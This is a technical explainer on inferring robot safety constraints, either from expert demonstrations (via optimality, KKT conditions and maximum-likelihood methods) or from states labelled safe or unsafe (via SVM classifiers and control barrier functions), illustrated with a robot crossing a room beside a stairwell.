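# Learning safety constraints from optimal behaviour or from labelled states

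## What does it mean to learn a safety constraint from data?

A safety constraint is a rule that certain states or actions must never occur, whatever task a machine performs. Engineers usually write such rules by hand, such as a speed limit, a minimum distance from people, or a maximum torque at a joint. Constraint learning is the attempt to infer the rule from data instead. The data may be recordings of someone who already obeys the rule, or examples that someone has labelled safe or unsafe. Most of the research comes from robotics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score.

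People learn constraints from data because many constraints are hard to write down. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Its owner would easily forget to say so. Other constraints change with circumstances. The safe gap between merging cars depends on speed, traffic and weather, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

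### A robot crossing a room

A wheeled robot has to cross a room from a door to a charging point, with an open stairwell in between that it has no map of. The robot's *state* is everything about it that affects what happens next. Here that is its position on the floor, though a faster robot's state would also include its velocity. An *action* is a command to the wheels, and the *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from door to charger. A *cost function* assigns each trajectory a number to minimize, such as path length. Papers on reinforcement learning usually maximize a reward instead, which is equivalent to minimizing its negative. The safety constraint divides the possible states into the *safe set*, which it allows, and the *unsafe set*, which contains all the others.

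Constraints can apply to actions as well as states. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts from a general model of a car with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the law may rule out states above 100 km/h, and a particular engine may rule out accelerations above 4 m/s². Neither limit appears in the general model, and no recording of that car on that road will show it exceeding either.

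Now suppose that someone who knows where the stairwell is drives the robot across. She is the demonstrator, or expert. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, write down the problem she is solving as a constrained optimisation. With x(t) for the state at step t, u(t) for the action, f for the dynamics and S for the safe set, its simplest form is:

- minimise c(x, u), the total cost of the trajectory,
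- subject to x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) at every step,
- with every action u(t) within the limits of the motors,
- with x(1) at the start and x(T) at the goal,
- and with x(t) in S at every step.

Whoever studies the recording afterwards has every item on this list except S, and the aim is to recover S or, equivalently, its complement. This assumes that the cost function is already known. When Scobee and Sastry studied people walking round an obstacle on the floor, they first recorded people crossing the floor without the obstacle and estimated the cost function from those walks. The setup also requires an exact formula for the dynamics, which is hard to obtain for a complicated machine. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace the formula with a model fitted to the demonstrations. Finally, the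 task must be separated from the safety rule beforehand. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats that separation as unrealistic where the data are people's preferences, which may mix several objectives in unknown proportions.

The last line of the problem is a *hard* constraint, since every step must stay inside S. Much of reinforcement learning uses a *soft* version, in which each state and action has a harm score (confusingly, this literature calls that score a cost too) and only the expected total has to stay within a budget. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) may then pass through bad states as long as it does so rarely. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) points out that a budget of zero turns the soft version into the hard one, and that safety rules are often hard.

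Learning a constraint is also different from learning a reward, which is the older problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Anwar and colleagues describe the contrast as "do this" against "do not do that". Adding the prohibition to the reward as a penalty would produce the same behaviour in the original room, but the behaviour can differ when the task changes. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest route earns 10 points and runs through a suspect state, the next best earns 9, and the expert always takes the second. Either a ban on the suspect state or a penalty of, say, 1.5 points would explain this choice. If the longer route then earns only 8 points, an agent trained on the penalty takes the shortest route, which still earns 8.5 after the penalty, while an agent trained on the ban continues to avoid the suspect state.

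### What the data can be, and what they cost

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and actions by an expert who obeyed the constraint while pursuing a task. Nobody has to enter an unsafe state to make one, but the expert must know the constraint, do the task well and be able to operate the machine. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) point out in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* that such experts are not always available, for instance when a person has to show a manipulation task to a robot whose body is very different from a human's.

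A *labelled state* is a single state marked safe or unsafe by a person, a sensor, a simulator or a computation. Asking people to judge one state after another takes a lot of work, as Chirra and colleagues stress, but a sensor can label states with almost none. In *Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions Using a Supervised Machine Learning Approach*, Srinivasan, Dabholkar and colleagues (2020) equip a simulated robot with LiDAR, a laser range-finder. They label the point where each returning beam hit an obstacle as unsafe, and the point a fixed distance back along the beam as safe. The robot gathers both labels without touching anything. This works because obstacles reflect light. LiDAR can't detect that a stretch of floor is too weak to bear the robot's weight. Labelling that floor unsafe requires prior knowledge, a calculation, a simulation or seeing something fall through it.

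Often the only labels available are for *whole trajectories*. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) describes settings in which supervision consists of approving or rejecting a complete run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) defines a trajectory as safe only if every segment of it is safe. If safety depends only on individual states, an approval therefore shows that every state on the path is safe, while a rejection shows only that at least one is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues cut trajectories into segments and ask about each one. Shorter segments locate the fault more precisely but require more questions. A correct rejection also requires that an unsafe run has taken place, ideally in a simulator.

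The remaining kind is *unconstrained data*, which is recorded behaviour that was not required to obey the constraint and has no safety labels. Many inverse constrained reinforcement learning methods generate it during learning, by training a policy and comparing the states it visits with those the expert visited. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) treats the demonstrations as examples of allowed behaviour and the policy's trajectories as a mixture that may include violations. Generating this data is easy with a good simulator, but on a real machine the policy may violate the constraint during data collection. Zhang and colleagues consider this a drawback of methods that depend on unconstrained data, including those that learn from a fixed dataset, because that dataset also had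 to be collected.

The distinction between these last two sorts of data is slight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* builds its labelled set by storing trajectories from an ordinary, unconstrained training run, then labelling them by a criterion hidden from the learner.

### Why safe examples leave the answer open

Suppose the only evidence is a set of safe trajectories across the room. Each trajectory establishes that the states on its path are safe, but gives no information about the rest of the floor. The trajectories are consistent with any unsafe set that avoids the visited states, from forbidding nothing to forbidding every unvisited state. If the floor has 100 cells and the trajectories cover 20 of them, 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) candidate sets remain.

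Each additional safe trajectory shrinks the area of floor that the strict answer rules out, but no number of them can contradict the lax answer, so more evidence of this kind does not close the gap between the two.

Something has to be added, such as an assumption about why the expert behaved as she did. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon. Two bridges lead towards a goal, and the expert takes the upper one although the lower one is quicker. In the real world a lion sits on the lower bridge, but the simulator used for training has no lion. If we assume the expert was trying to be quick, a ban on the lower bridge would explain her detour. Demonstrations can then be evidence about places nobody visited, because the expert passed up a quicker route through them. This inference depends on the assumption about her goal being correct.

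The alternative is to train a classifier on states labelled safe and unsafe. This requires no expert, and so no theory of an expert's motives, but a person or some other source must supply the unsafe examples.

Assuming that the expert behaves optimally, or adding labels for unsafe states, can rule out the answer that nothing is forbidden, but neither rules out the strict answer that everything off the recorded path is forbidden. Under the strict answer, the recorded path is optimal among the paths still allowed, and every state labelled unsafe is already forbidden.

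Some methods even favour a constraint that forbids everything not demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry model the expert as choosing among the permitted trajectories, with probability growing exponentially in the reward. Because the probabilities must sum to one, forbidding a trajectory that is absent from the demonstrations raises the probability of the demonstrated ones. If the candidate constraint sets are not limited, the best fit therefore forbids every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues call this a trivial solution. Kim and colleagues object that such a constraint forbids all behaviour the expert didn't take, when it should forbid only the unsafe behaviour.

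In 2023, Lindner and colleagues proposed a method that deliberately adopts the strict answer. It assumes that any unseen behaviour is unsafe and restricts the machine to mixtures of what the demonstrators did. It does not need to know what the demonstrators were optimising. Kim and colleagues, who propose a rival method, object that a machine limited to replaying old behaviour may do very badly at a new task. That seems right for the robot in the room, which would have no permitted way to reach the window if every recorded run ended at the charger.

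Evidence that other parts of the floor are safe does count against the strict answer. Kim and colleagues get it from demonstrations of different tasks in the same environment, which cover more of the states. Safe labels on states that no demonstration reached would also work. Without such evidence, one can prefer small unsafe sets. Scobee and Sastry add one prohibition at a time, always the one that best explains the demonstrations, and stop when the next would improve the fit too little.

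### Two ways to be wrong

A learned safe set will usually include some unsafe states (*false-safe* errors) or exclude some safe ones (*false-unsafe* errors). A rule that forbids nothing makes every possible false-safe error and no false-unsafe ones. Forbidding every unvisited state avoids false-safe errors but excludes all the safe states that were not visited.

A false-safe error can send the robot down the stairs, while a false-unsafe error usually sends it around a harmless piece of floor. Srinivasan and colleagues account for this difference when they train their classifier, a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between two groups of points. They set an infinite penalty for leaving an unsafe training point on the safe side and a finite penalty for the opposite mistake. The resulting guarantee covers the unsafe points that the sensor sampled. Between those points, safety depends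 on the sensor being fine enough to capture the shape of the obstacle.

The method of Chirra and colleagues also tends to misclassify safe states as unsafe, but for a different reason. It labels every state in a rejected segment unsafe, so safe states in that segment get the wrong label. It then classifies a state as unsafe if it appears more often in rejected segments than in approved ones. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe state never appears in an approved segment. So if the feedback also covers every state, the method's only errors are safe states classified as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues expect more data or shorter segments to reduce these errors, but they can guarantee that none remain only when each segment is a single state.

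However, too much caution can stop the robot from completing its task. If a false-unsafe error closes the only doorway, the robot never reaches the charger. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) aim to balance being conservative against favouring high-reward trajectories that may include unsafe steps. The right balance depends on what the unsafe set contains, because falling down a stairwell is much worse than scuffing a skirting board. A single accuracy figure is little help in choosing that balance. If the stairwell takes up 5 per cent of the floor, a rule that forbids nothing still classifies 95 per cent of the floor correctly.

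## How can optimal behaviour show that unvisited states are unsafe?

Suppose the charger is 8 metres from the door in a straight line, and the expert drives the robot there along a path of 10 metres. If she wanted the shortest path, something must have kept her from driving straight. Chou and colleagues built their 2018 algorithm on this inference, which has three premises:

1. The recorded trajectory obeys the hidden constraint at every step.
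2. No trajectory that obeys both the hidden constraint and the known ones costs less than the recorded one, where the cost (here path length) is a known function.
3. The straight path costs less and obeys all the known constraints. It has the same start and goal, and the robot's motors and dynamics allow it.

If the straight path lay entirely in the safe set, it would be an allowed trajectory with a lower cost than the expert's, which contradicts the second premise. So the straight path must leave the safe set somewhere, even though nobody has driven along it. The same reasoning applies to every other trajectory that satisfies the third premise, such as a gentler detour of 9 metres.

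The second premise is hard to satisfy because the expert must have found the best allowed path, not just a safe one. The third is also hard to satisfy, because whoever studies the recording must know everything else that could have prevented the expert from taking the shorter path. If the robot cannot turn tightly enough to get onto the straight line, that explains the detour without any safety constraint. The alternative must also be strictly shorter than the expert's path. A second 10-metre path on the other side of the room may be safe too, because an expert who cares only about length has no reason to prefer either one.

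The argument shows that the straight path contains an unsafe state, but not which one. Suppose the floor is divided into one-metre squares and the robot moves one square at a time along rows and columns. The door and the charger are in the same row, eight moves apart, with seven squares between them. The robot has to undo any sideways move later, so path lengths increase in steps of two, and the straight path is the only one with fewer than 10 moves.

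Suppose the stairwell occupies only the fourth of the seven squares. The expert can step sideways at once, drive along the neighbouring row and step back at the end, which takes 10 moves. This recording shows that at least one of the seven squares is unsafe, which rules out only one of the 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of safe and unsafe squares.

She can also drive straight for three squares, go round the fourth, and rejoin the row at the fifth. This route also takes 10 moves, so it is equally optimal. She has now driven over six of the seven squares on the straight path, so the unsafe one must be the fourth. This recording locates the stairwell exactly, while the other barely narrows down its position, even though both show the same expert taking 10 moves under the same constraint.

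### Sampling the cheaper trajectories

On a real floor the robot can move in any direction, and infinitely many trajectories are better than the expert's under the task's objective. Chou and colleagues sample them using hit-and-run, which treats each trajectory as one point in a high-dimensional space. For example, a 50-step trajectory with two position coordinates and two motor commands per step is a point in 200 dimensions. The trajectories that achieve a better objective value than the demonstration and obey the known constraints form a region of that space.

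Hit-and-run starts from a point inside the region and picks a direction at random. It then jumps a random distance in that direction, without leaving the region, and repeats from the new point. After enough jumps, the points are spread evenly over the region. Each point is a trajectory that must be unsafe somewhere if the premises hold.

The difficult part is finding where the line leaves the region. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the region is an ellipsoid before the motor limits are applied, and solving a quadratic equation gives the two points where the line crosses its boundary. Other convex costs need a numerical search. With nonlinear dynamics, the region may not be convex, so the line may leave it and enter it again. The algorithm then guesses a point on the line, and if the point falls outside the region, it shortens the search interval to that point and guesses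 again. The samples still converge to an even spread over the region, but more slowly.

Random changes to a trajectory also tend to violate the dynamics, since they can make the robot jump between places. For linear systems, the 2018 algorithm fixes this by recomputing each state from the previous state and command. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) samples only the commands and runs them through a simulator. The simulator produces states the robot could reach, so nobody has to write the dynamics as a formula.

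### From cheaper trajectories to unsafe cells

The next step is to find unsafe sets that fit all this evidence. The 2018 algorithm divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), equal to 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. It then looks for values that satisfy two conditions:

- for every demonstration, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is 0,
- for every sampled cheaper trajectory, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is at least 1.

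This is an integer program, a problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers, and standard solvers can handle it. In the grid example, the straight path gives the condition O(1) + O(2) + … + O(7) ≥ 1. The first recording doesn't constrain these seven squares any further, so 127 combinations of values remain. The second recording sets every variable except O(4) to zero, so O(4) must be 1.

A lower-cost trajectory is therefore most informative when all but one of its cells are already known to be safe. Chou and colleagues look for such trajectories by holding most of the demonstration fixed and varying only a short piece. If the new trajectory differs from the demonstration in a single state, that state must be unsafe, because every other state on it comes from the safe demonstration. Showing that one undecided cell is unsafe halves the number of candidate unsafe sets. A long trajectory through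 many undecided cells rules out only the candidates in which all of those cells are safe.

Sampling pieces of a trajectory separately works when lowering the cost of one piece always lowers the total cost. This is true of path length, which is a sum over steps, but not of peak speed. Slowing the robot down on a stretch where it was already slow leaves the peak unchanged, so the new trajectory has the same cost as the old one and gives no evidence that any state is unsafe. Sampling also fails if the dynamics allow only one sequence of commands to take the robot from one end of the piece to the other, because there is no alternative to sample.

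### Proving that a cell is unsafe

Usually many unsafe sets satisfy the integer program, and the solver returns one of them. A cell that is unsafe in this solution may be safe in another, so a single solution proves little. The set of all solutions is called the *version space*, and a cell is *guaranteed unsafe* if it is unsafe in all of them.

Listing all the candidates would take far too long on a large grid, so the algorithm tests one cell at a time. It adds the condition that the cell is safe and runs the solver. If no solution exists, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. After the second recording in the grid example, setting O(4) to 0 makes every term in the sum zero, so the sum cannot reach 1 and the fourth square must be unsafe. After the first recording, the solver can set O(4) to 0 and mark the third square unsafe instead, so the fourth square could be safe or unsafe. A grid of G cells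 needs at most G tests, which can run in parallel. Cells on a demonstration need no test.

If the premises hold, the guarantee follows because the true unsafe set satisfies all the conditions and is therefore one of the candidates. Anything all the candidates have in common must also be true of that set.

Dividing a continuous space into cells can undermine this guarantee. Chou and colleagues' proof assumes that each cell is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and that each sampled trajectory has at least one recorded point in every cell it crosses. Without the second assumption, a trajectory could cross the stairwell between two recorded points, and the solver would have to mark a safe cell elsewhere on the path as unsafe. The guarantee then holds only for the unsafe set enlarged by a margin.

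In one of the paper's simulations, the algorithm wrongly marked a cluster of safe cells as unsafe. The simulation used a Dubins' car, a standard model of a vehicle that moves forward at a fixed speed and can only steer. Some sampled trajectories took a shortcut through the real unsafe set, which saved enough to allow a detour through the safe cells, an area that no demonstration had covered. If a later demonstration passes through one of these cells, the algorithm drops the sampled trajectory that led to the mistake.

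The guaranteed set is also often much smaller than the true one. When a planner needs a complete map, the algorithm can choose the candidate that best fits a prior preference, such as neighbouring cells having the same label. With this preference, it recovered a U-shaped unsafe set without error in a simple two-dimensional simulation. A map chosen this way is not guaranteed to be correct, because its accuracy depends on whether the preference suits the real constraint.

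### Replacing the grid with a shape

A grid becomes unmanageable as the number of dimensions grows. A robot arm with seven joints needs ten million cells if each axis is divided into ten. The grid also can't generalise from safe cells to their neighbours, so a cell is guaranteed safe only if a demonstration has visited it.

Both problems are smaller if the constraint depends on a few quantities that can be computed from the state. Chou and colleagues give the example of a robot that slips on steep ground. They divided the range of possible slopes, rather than the terrain, into cells 0.005 wide. All points with the same slope share a cell, so one trajectory provides information about places far from its path. From a single safe trajectory over a hilly landscape, the method recovered the true slope limit of 0.05 exactly.

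The 2019 paper generalises this idea by assuming that the unsafe set has a known shape with unknown parameters θ, such as a box whose edges are unknown. The solver searches for values of θ that keep every demonstrated state outside the box and put at least one state of every trajectory that does better on the objective than the demonstration inside it. If two opposite corners of a rectangle are known to be unsafe, any box containing both must contain the whole rectangle, so the whole rectangle is guaranteed unsafe even if no trajectory passes through most of it.

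A planner can then check any state by running the program twice, once with the state forced to be safe and once with it forced to be unsafe. The state is guaranteed safe if the unsafe version has no solution, and guaranteed unsafe if the safe version has none. If both versions have solutions, the state could be either safe or unsafe given the data. When the number of boxes is unknown, Chou and colleagues start with a simple shape and add boxes only as needed to fit the data.

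The proof applies only if the unsafe set has the shape built into the program. If the true set is L-shaped but the program allows only a single box, the true set is not among the candidates.

### The local version: the KKT conditions

The argument so far assumes that the expert found the lowest-cost safe trajectory. People often choose a reasonable route and improve it until no small change helps, which makes the result only *locally optimal*. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) show how to learn from such demonstrations without sampling any lower-cost trajectories.

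They use the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities from optimisation theory. Write ξ for the whole trajectory and c(ξ) for its cost. The known equations h(ξ) = 0 contain the dynamics, the start and the goal. The known limits k(ξ) ≤ 0 contain such things as maximum motor power. The hidden constraint is g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0, with unknown parameters θ. If ξ is locally optimal, there must be numbers μ, λ and ν, called multipliers, for which the following hold:

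- Primal feasibility: h(ξ) = 0, k(ξ) ≤ 0 and g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0. The trajectory obeys every constraint, including the hidden one.
- Non-negative multipliers: μ ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0. A limit can push the trajectory back towards the allowed side but cannot pull it towards the forbidden side. The multipliers ν of the equations can have either sign.
- Complementary slackness: μᵢkᵢ(ξ) = 0 and λᵢgᵢ(ξ, θ) = 0 for every i. A limit that the trajectory does not touch has a multiplier of zero and exerts no push.
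- Stationarity: ∇c(ξ) + μ·∇k(ξ) + λ·∇g(ξ, θ) + ν·∇h(ξ) = 0. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction and rate of steepest increase. Wherever a small change to the trajectory would lower the cost, the constraints push back with exactly the same strength.

An engineer planning a route uses these conditions to find the trajectory from a known constraint, but here we already know the trajectory, so we use them as equations for θ and the multipliers.

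In the 10-metre detour, the door and the charger are at opposite ends of an 8-metre line. The robot drives straight from the door to a point level with the middle of the line and y metres to one side, then straight to the charger. By Pythagoras, each leg is √(16 + y²) metres long, so the cost is c(y) = 2√(16 + y²). The expert chose y = 3, which gives two legs of 5 metres. Suppose the hidden rule is that the robot must pass at least θ metres to that side, so that g(y, θ) = θ − y ≤ 0.

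The cost changes with y at the rate 2y/√(16 + y²), which is 1.2 at y = 3. The constraint function changes at the rate −1. Stationarity therefore requires 1.2 − λ = 0, so λ = 1.2. Complementary slackness requires 1.2 × (θ − 3) = 0, so θ = 3 and the boundary of the safe set passes through the expert's turning point.

The hidden constraint is *binding* here: the demonstration touches it, and it keeps the cost from falling further. The size of the multiplier measures how much her cost would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly. If the boundary moved 1 centimetre towards the straight line, her path could be about 1.2 centimetres shorter. If she had driven straight, y and the slope of the cost would both be zero, so λ would be zero too. Slackness would then hold for any θ, and primal feasibility would show only that θ is at most 0.

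In this small example, only the hidden constraint can balance the slope of the cost. On a real trajectory, the known limits and the dynamics also appear in the stationarity equation, so the hidden constraint is needed only to balance whatever they leave over. If a motor's power limit accounts for a wide turn, the hidden constraint's multiplier can be zero, and the turn is not evidence of an obstacle.

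In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) call a state *tight* if a demonstration touches the hidden boundary there. From each tight state they get a point on the boundary and an estimate of the constraint's gradient, which points towards the forbidden side. They then choose new starts and goals so that the next demonstration is likely to touch the boundary where its location is still uncertain.

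*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) notes that an optimal solution has to satisfy these conditions only if the constraints meet certain regularity requirements, known as constraint qualifications. If the rule in the example were written as (θ − y)³ ≤ 0, it would allow the same paths, but its slope at the boundary would be zero. Stationarity would then become 1.2 + λ × 0 = 0, which no multiplier can satisfy, even though the expert's path would still be optimal.

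Chou and colleagues turn the conditions into another integer program. Complementary slackness requires one of two factors to be zero, and the solver chooses which by setting a variable to 0 or 1. For unsafe sets built from boxes with unknown edges, the solver can find θ exactly. For some more complicated shapes, they replace the product of λ and the gradient with a free variable. The program can then no longer recover θ, but it can still test individual states. As before, the test adds the constraint that a state is safe. If no θ and multipliers then satisfy the conditions, the state is guaranteed unsafe.

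### What local optimality gives up

The result θ = 3 assumed that the robot must keep to one side of a line. Suppose the hidden constraint could instead be a thin barrier of any length, pointing from the expert's turning point towards the straight path. A barrier 10 centimetres long would satisfy the KKT conditions, because any small shift towards the straight path would run into it. The lower-cost argument rules this barrier out, because it would leave open a path that passes 1 metre to the side of the straight path and measures only 2√17, or about 8.25 metres. An expert who had found the best path would have taken it.

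In a similar case in the 2020 paper, the true obstacle is a box, but a horizontal line with no area is enough to make the demonstrations locally optimal. The KKT conditions therefore guarantee no unsafe area, while the lower-cost argument guarantees some. Chou and colleagues prove more generally that, starting from the same possible shapes, globally optimal demonstrations together with all their lower-cost alternatives can show that a state is unsafe whenever locally optimal demonstrations can.

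Assuming only local optimality is safer when the demonstrations are only locally optimal. An expert who goes round the longer side of an obstacle may be following a locally optimal path, even though a shorter safe path exists on the other side. The lower-cost argument would wrongly treat that shorter path as unsafe, whereas the KKT conditions don't imply that it is safe or unsafe.

The theoretical advantage of the lower-cost argument also depends on sampling every lower-cost trajectory, which is unrealistic for complicated machines. In one test, a robot arm with seven joints serves drinks at a bar without spilling them, hitting the furniture or crowding the customer. The test had 15 unknown parameters and used five demonstrations that people gave in virtual reality. The KKT method found the complete safe and unsafe sets, and solving for the parameters took about 17 seconds. The 2019 sampling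 method failed to identify the bar top and the cabinet as unsafe because it could not process enough trajectories.

Those five demonstrations were not exactly optimal, even locally. Chou and colleagues therefore had the solver minimise violations of stationarity and slackness instead of requiring both conditions to hold exactly. The formal guarantee no longer applies after this change, because nobody knows in general how a given excess cost translates into violations of the conditions. The accurate result at the bar is encouraging, but it comes from a single set-up in which the assumed shapes were correct.

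Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine both arguments. They train a neural network to represent the constraint and penalise the network when the demonstrations violate approximate KKT conditions. They also use a fitted model of the dynamics to generate trajectories that stay near the demonstrations but would have earned more reward, and treat these as artificial examples of unsafe behaviour. These examples provide evidence about states away from the demonstrations, where the local KKT conditions provide little when the shape of the constraint is unknown.

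### The probabilistic version

The partly random expert of Scobee and Sastry need not be exactly optimal. With R(ξ) for the total reward, or return, of trajectory ξ and C for a candidate set of prohibitions, their model gives each trajectory the probability

P(ξ | C) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if C allows ξ, and 0 if C forbids it.

Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over all the trajectories that C allows, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how strictly the expert pursues reward. At β = 0 she chooses among the allowed trajectories at random, and as β grows she approaches a perfect optimiser.

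Suppose an expert can take a route of 8 metres or one of 10 metres, with the return equal to minus the length and β = 1. If nothing is forbidden, the shorter route is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the longer one, so she takes the longer route with probability 0.12. That probability rises to 1 if the shorter route is forbidden. If a prohibition and no prohibition were equally likely beforehand, one recording of the longer route makes the prohibition about 8.4 times as likely as no prohibition. Three independent recordings of it raise the factor to about 590. For a careless expert with β = 0.1, a single recording gives a factor of only 2.2.

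A shorter route that the expert passed up is therefore strong evidence of a prohibition, but no longer proof, because the model allows for an expert who sometimes takes a longer route than necessary. It assigns violations zero probability, so a single recording of the expert taking the shorter route would rule out the prohibition, even if the expert had broken it only once, by mistake.

With many possible trajectories, the best candidate is the one that forbids no demonstration and makes Z(C) as small as possible. The algorithm adds prohibitions one at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely an expert who obeys only the existing prohibitions is to encounter each state, action or other feature at some point, then forbids the most probable one that no demonstration contains. This search can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that its prohibitions always remove at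 least 63 per cent of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

The method finds a prohibition only if it changes what the expert would probably have done. In a simulated 9-by-9 grid, with the start in the bottom-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right, the algorithm failed to detect that moves up and to the left were forbidden, because someone heading for that goal would rarely make such a move anyway. The same thing happened in the study of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle. The algorithm found an obstacle in the middle but left some of its cells unmarked, because the cells it had marked already made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells that were not part of the obstacle. The unmarked obstacle cells hardly matter for predicting these walkers, but a robot with a different start and goal might drive through them.

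The original formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend it to systems in which chance affects the next state. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) approximates continuous systems with a finite set of states so that the same calculation applies, and tests this on a pendulum.

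### What each version must know

The three versions need different information before they can draw any conclusion from a recording:

- *The cost.* The lower-cost argument needs the exact cost function, because a small error can change which trajectories count as cheaper. The KKT method can leave some weights in the cost unknown and solve for them together with the constraint. The probabilistic version needs the reward and its scale β, which determines how much each detour counts.
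- *The dynamics.* Sampling cheaper trajectories requires only a simulator. The KKT conditions need a formula that can be differentiated, or a fitted model that can stand in for it. The original probabilistic method needs a finite list of states and the probability of moving from each one to the others.
- *The form of the constraint.* The grid method needs a division into cells that matches the true boundary. The parametric and KKT methods need a family of shapes that contains the true unsafe set, though they can add boxes as the data require. Scobee and Sastry need a list of possible prohibitions and a rule for when to stop adding them.
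- *The quality of the expert.* The lower-cost argument requires the best safe trajectory, or a known limit on how far the expert falls short of it. With a limit of 25 per cent, the 10-metre detour would prove nothing about the 8-metre path. The KKT conditions require only that no small safe change would have helped. The probabilistic version accepts inefficient routes, as long as none of them breaks the constraint.

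## How is a safe set learned from labelled states?

The methods in the previous section work backwards from an expert's choices. Training a classifier requires neither an expert nor a cost function. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect some states, such as points on the floor.
2. Label each one safe (+1) or unsafe (−1).
3. Fit a function h(x) that is positive at the safe states and negative at the unsafe ones.
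4. Add h(x) ≥ 0 to the robot's planning problem as a constraint.

The states where h(x) = 0 form the learned boundary. The collected states can come from a good driver, a bad driver or a random sample, as long as the labels are right. The labels cover only those states, so the fitted function classifies the rest of the floor by treating nearby states as alike. This assumption replaces the assumption that an expert behaved optimally.

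### Fitting the boundary

Srinivasan and colleagues fit h with a support vector machine. Write φ(x) for a list of features computed from the state, and let h(x) = w·φ(x) + b. Training chooses the weights w and the offset b that

- minimise ½‖w‖² + C⁺ Σ ξᵢ + C⁻ Σ ξⱼ, where the first sum runs over the safe states and the second over the unsafe ones,
- subject to yᵢh(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every state, where yᵢ is the state's label.

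A safe state should score at least 1 and an unsafe state at most −1, and ξ measures how far a state misses its target. The term ½‖w‖² favours a function that changes gradually, which keeps the boundary away from both groups of points. C⁺ and C⁻ are the penalties for misses on safe and unsafe states. C⁻ is infinite and C⁺ is finite, so every unsafe training state must score −1 or less.

Suppose the robot drives in a straight line from the door towards the stairwell. Someone labels the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres from the door safe, and the points at 3.5, 5, 6 and 7 metres unsafe. For simplicity, h is a linear function of distance, so there is only one boundary. If both penalties equal 10, the best boundary is at 4 metres, which leaves the unsafe point at 3.5 metres on the safe side. With C⁻ infinite and C⁺ still 10, the boundary moves back to 2.75 metres. The point at 3.5 metres is now on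 the unsafe side, but so are the safe points at 3 and 4 metres.

Setting h = −1 everywhere always avoids the infinite penalty, because it labels the whole floor unsafe. The finite penalty for labelling safe states unsafe favours functions that classify more of those states correctly.

With a linear function, one awkward point can cause a lot of safe floor to be classified as unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues instead use a Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of two states x and x′ as exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ²). The boundary can then curve around an obstacle, and the width σ controls how far each label's influence extends. The boundary also depends on how far in front of each obstacle the safe points from the laser scan lie. A larger distance tends to leave a wider strip of safe floor classified as unsafe.

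They tested the method in simulation with five elliptical obstacles, and compared the robot's paths with those it takes when its controller has the true boundaries. When the robot scanned all the obstacles before setting off, the correlation between the two sets of paths averaged 0.99 over ten test cases. When it had to refit the boundary from new scans as it drove, the average was 0.92. The safety guarantee in the second case is only local, because the robot has no data on obstacles it has not yet scanned.

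### Can the robot stay inside?

A boundary can classify every point on the floor correctly and still not protect the robot. Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the stairwell, heading straight for it at 2 metres per second, and can brake at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. It needs 4 metres to stop, so it will go over the edge unless it can steer away in time, even though a stationary robot would be safe at the same point.

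So the learned safe set needs a further property: from every state inside it, some available action must keep the robot inside. A function h with this property is a *control barrier function*. Write the dynamics as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes and u is the action. The barrier condition is that for every state x in the safe set there is an allowed action u with

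∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h. Far inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly, but at the boundary h is zero and must not fall. Under mild smoothness conditions, a robot that starts inside the safe set and always takes an action satisfying this inequality stays inside.

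The robot is at distance p from the stairwell and moves towards it at speed v, with acceleration a. Setting h = p fails, because p changes at the rate −v and the condition therefore requires −v ≥ 0 at the edge. This is false for any approaching robot, and the motors cannot change v instantly to make it true.

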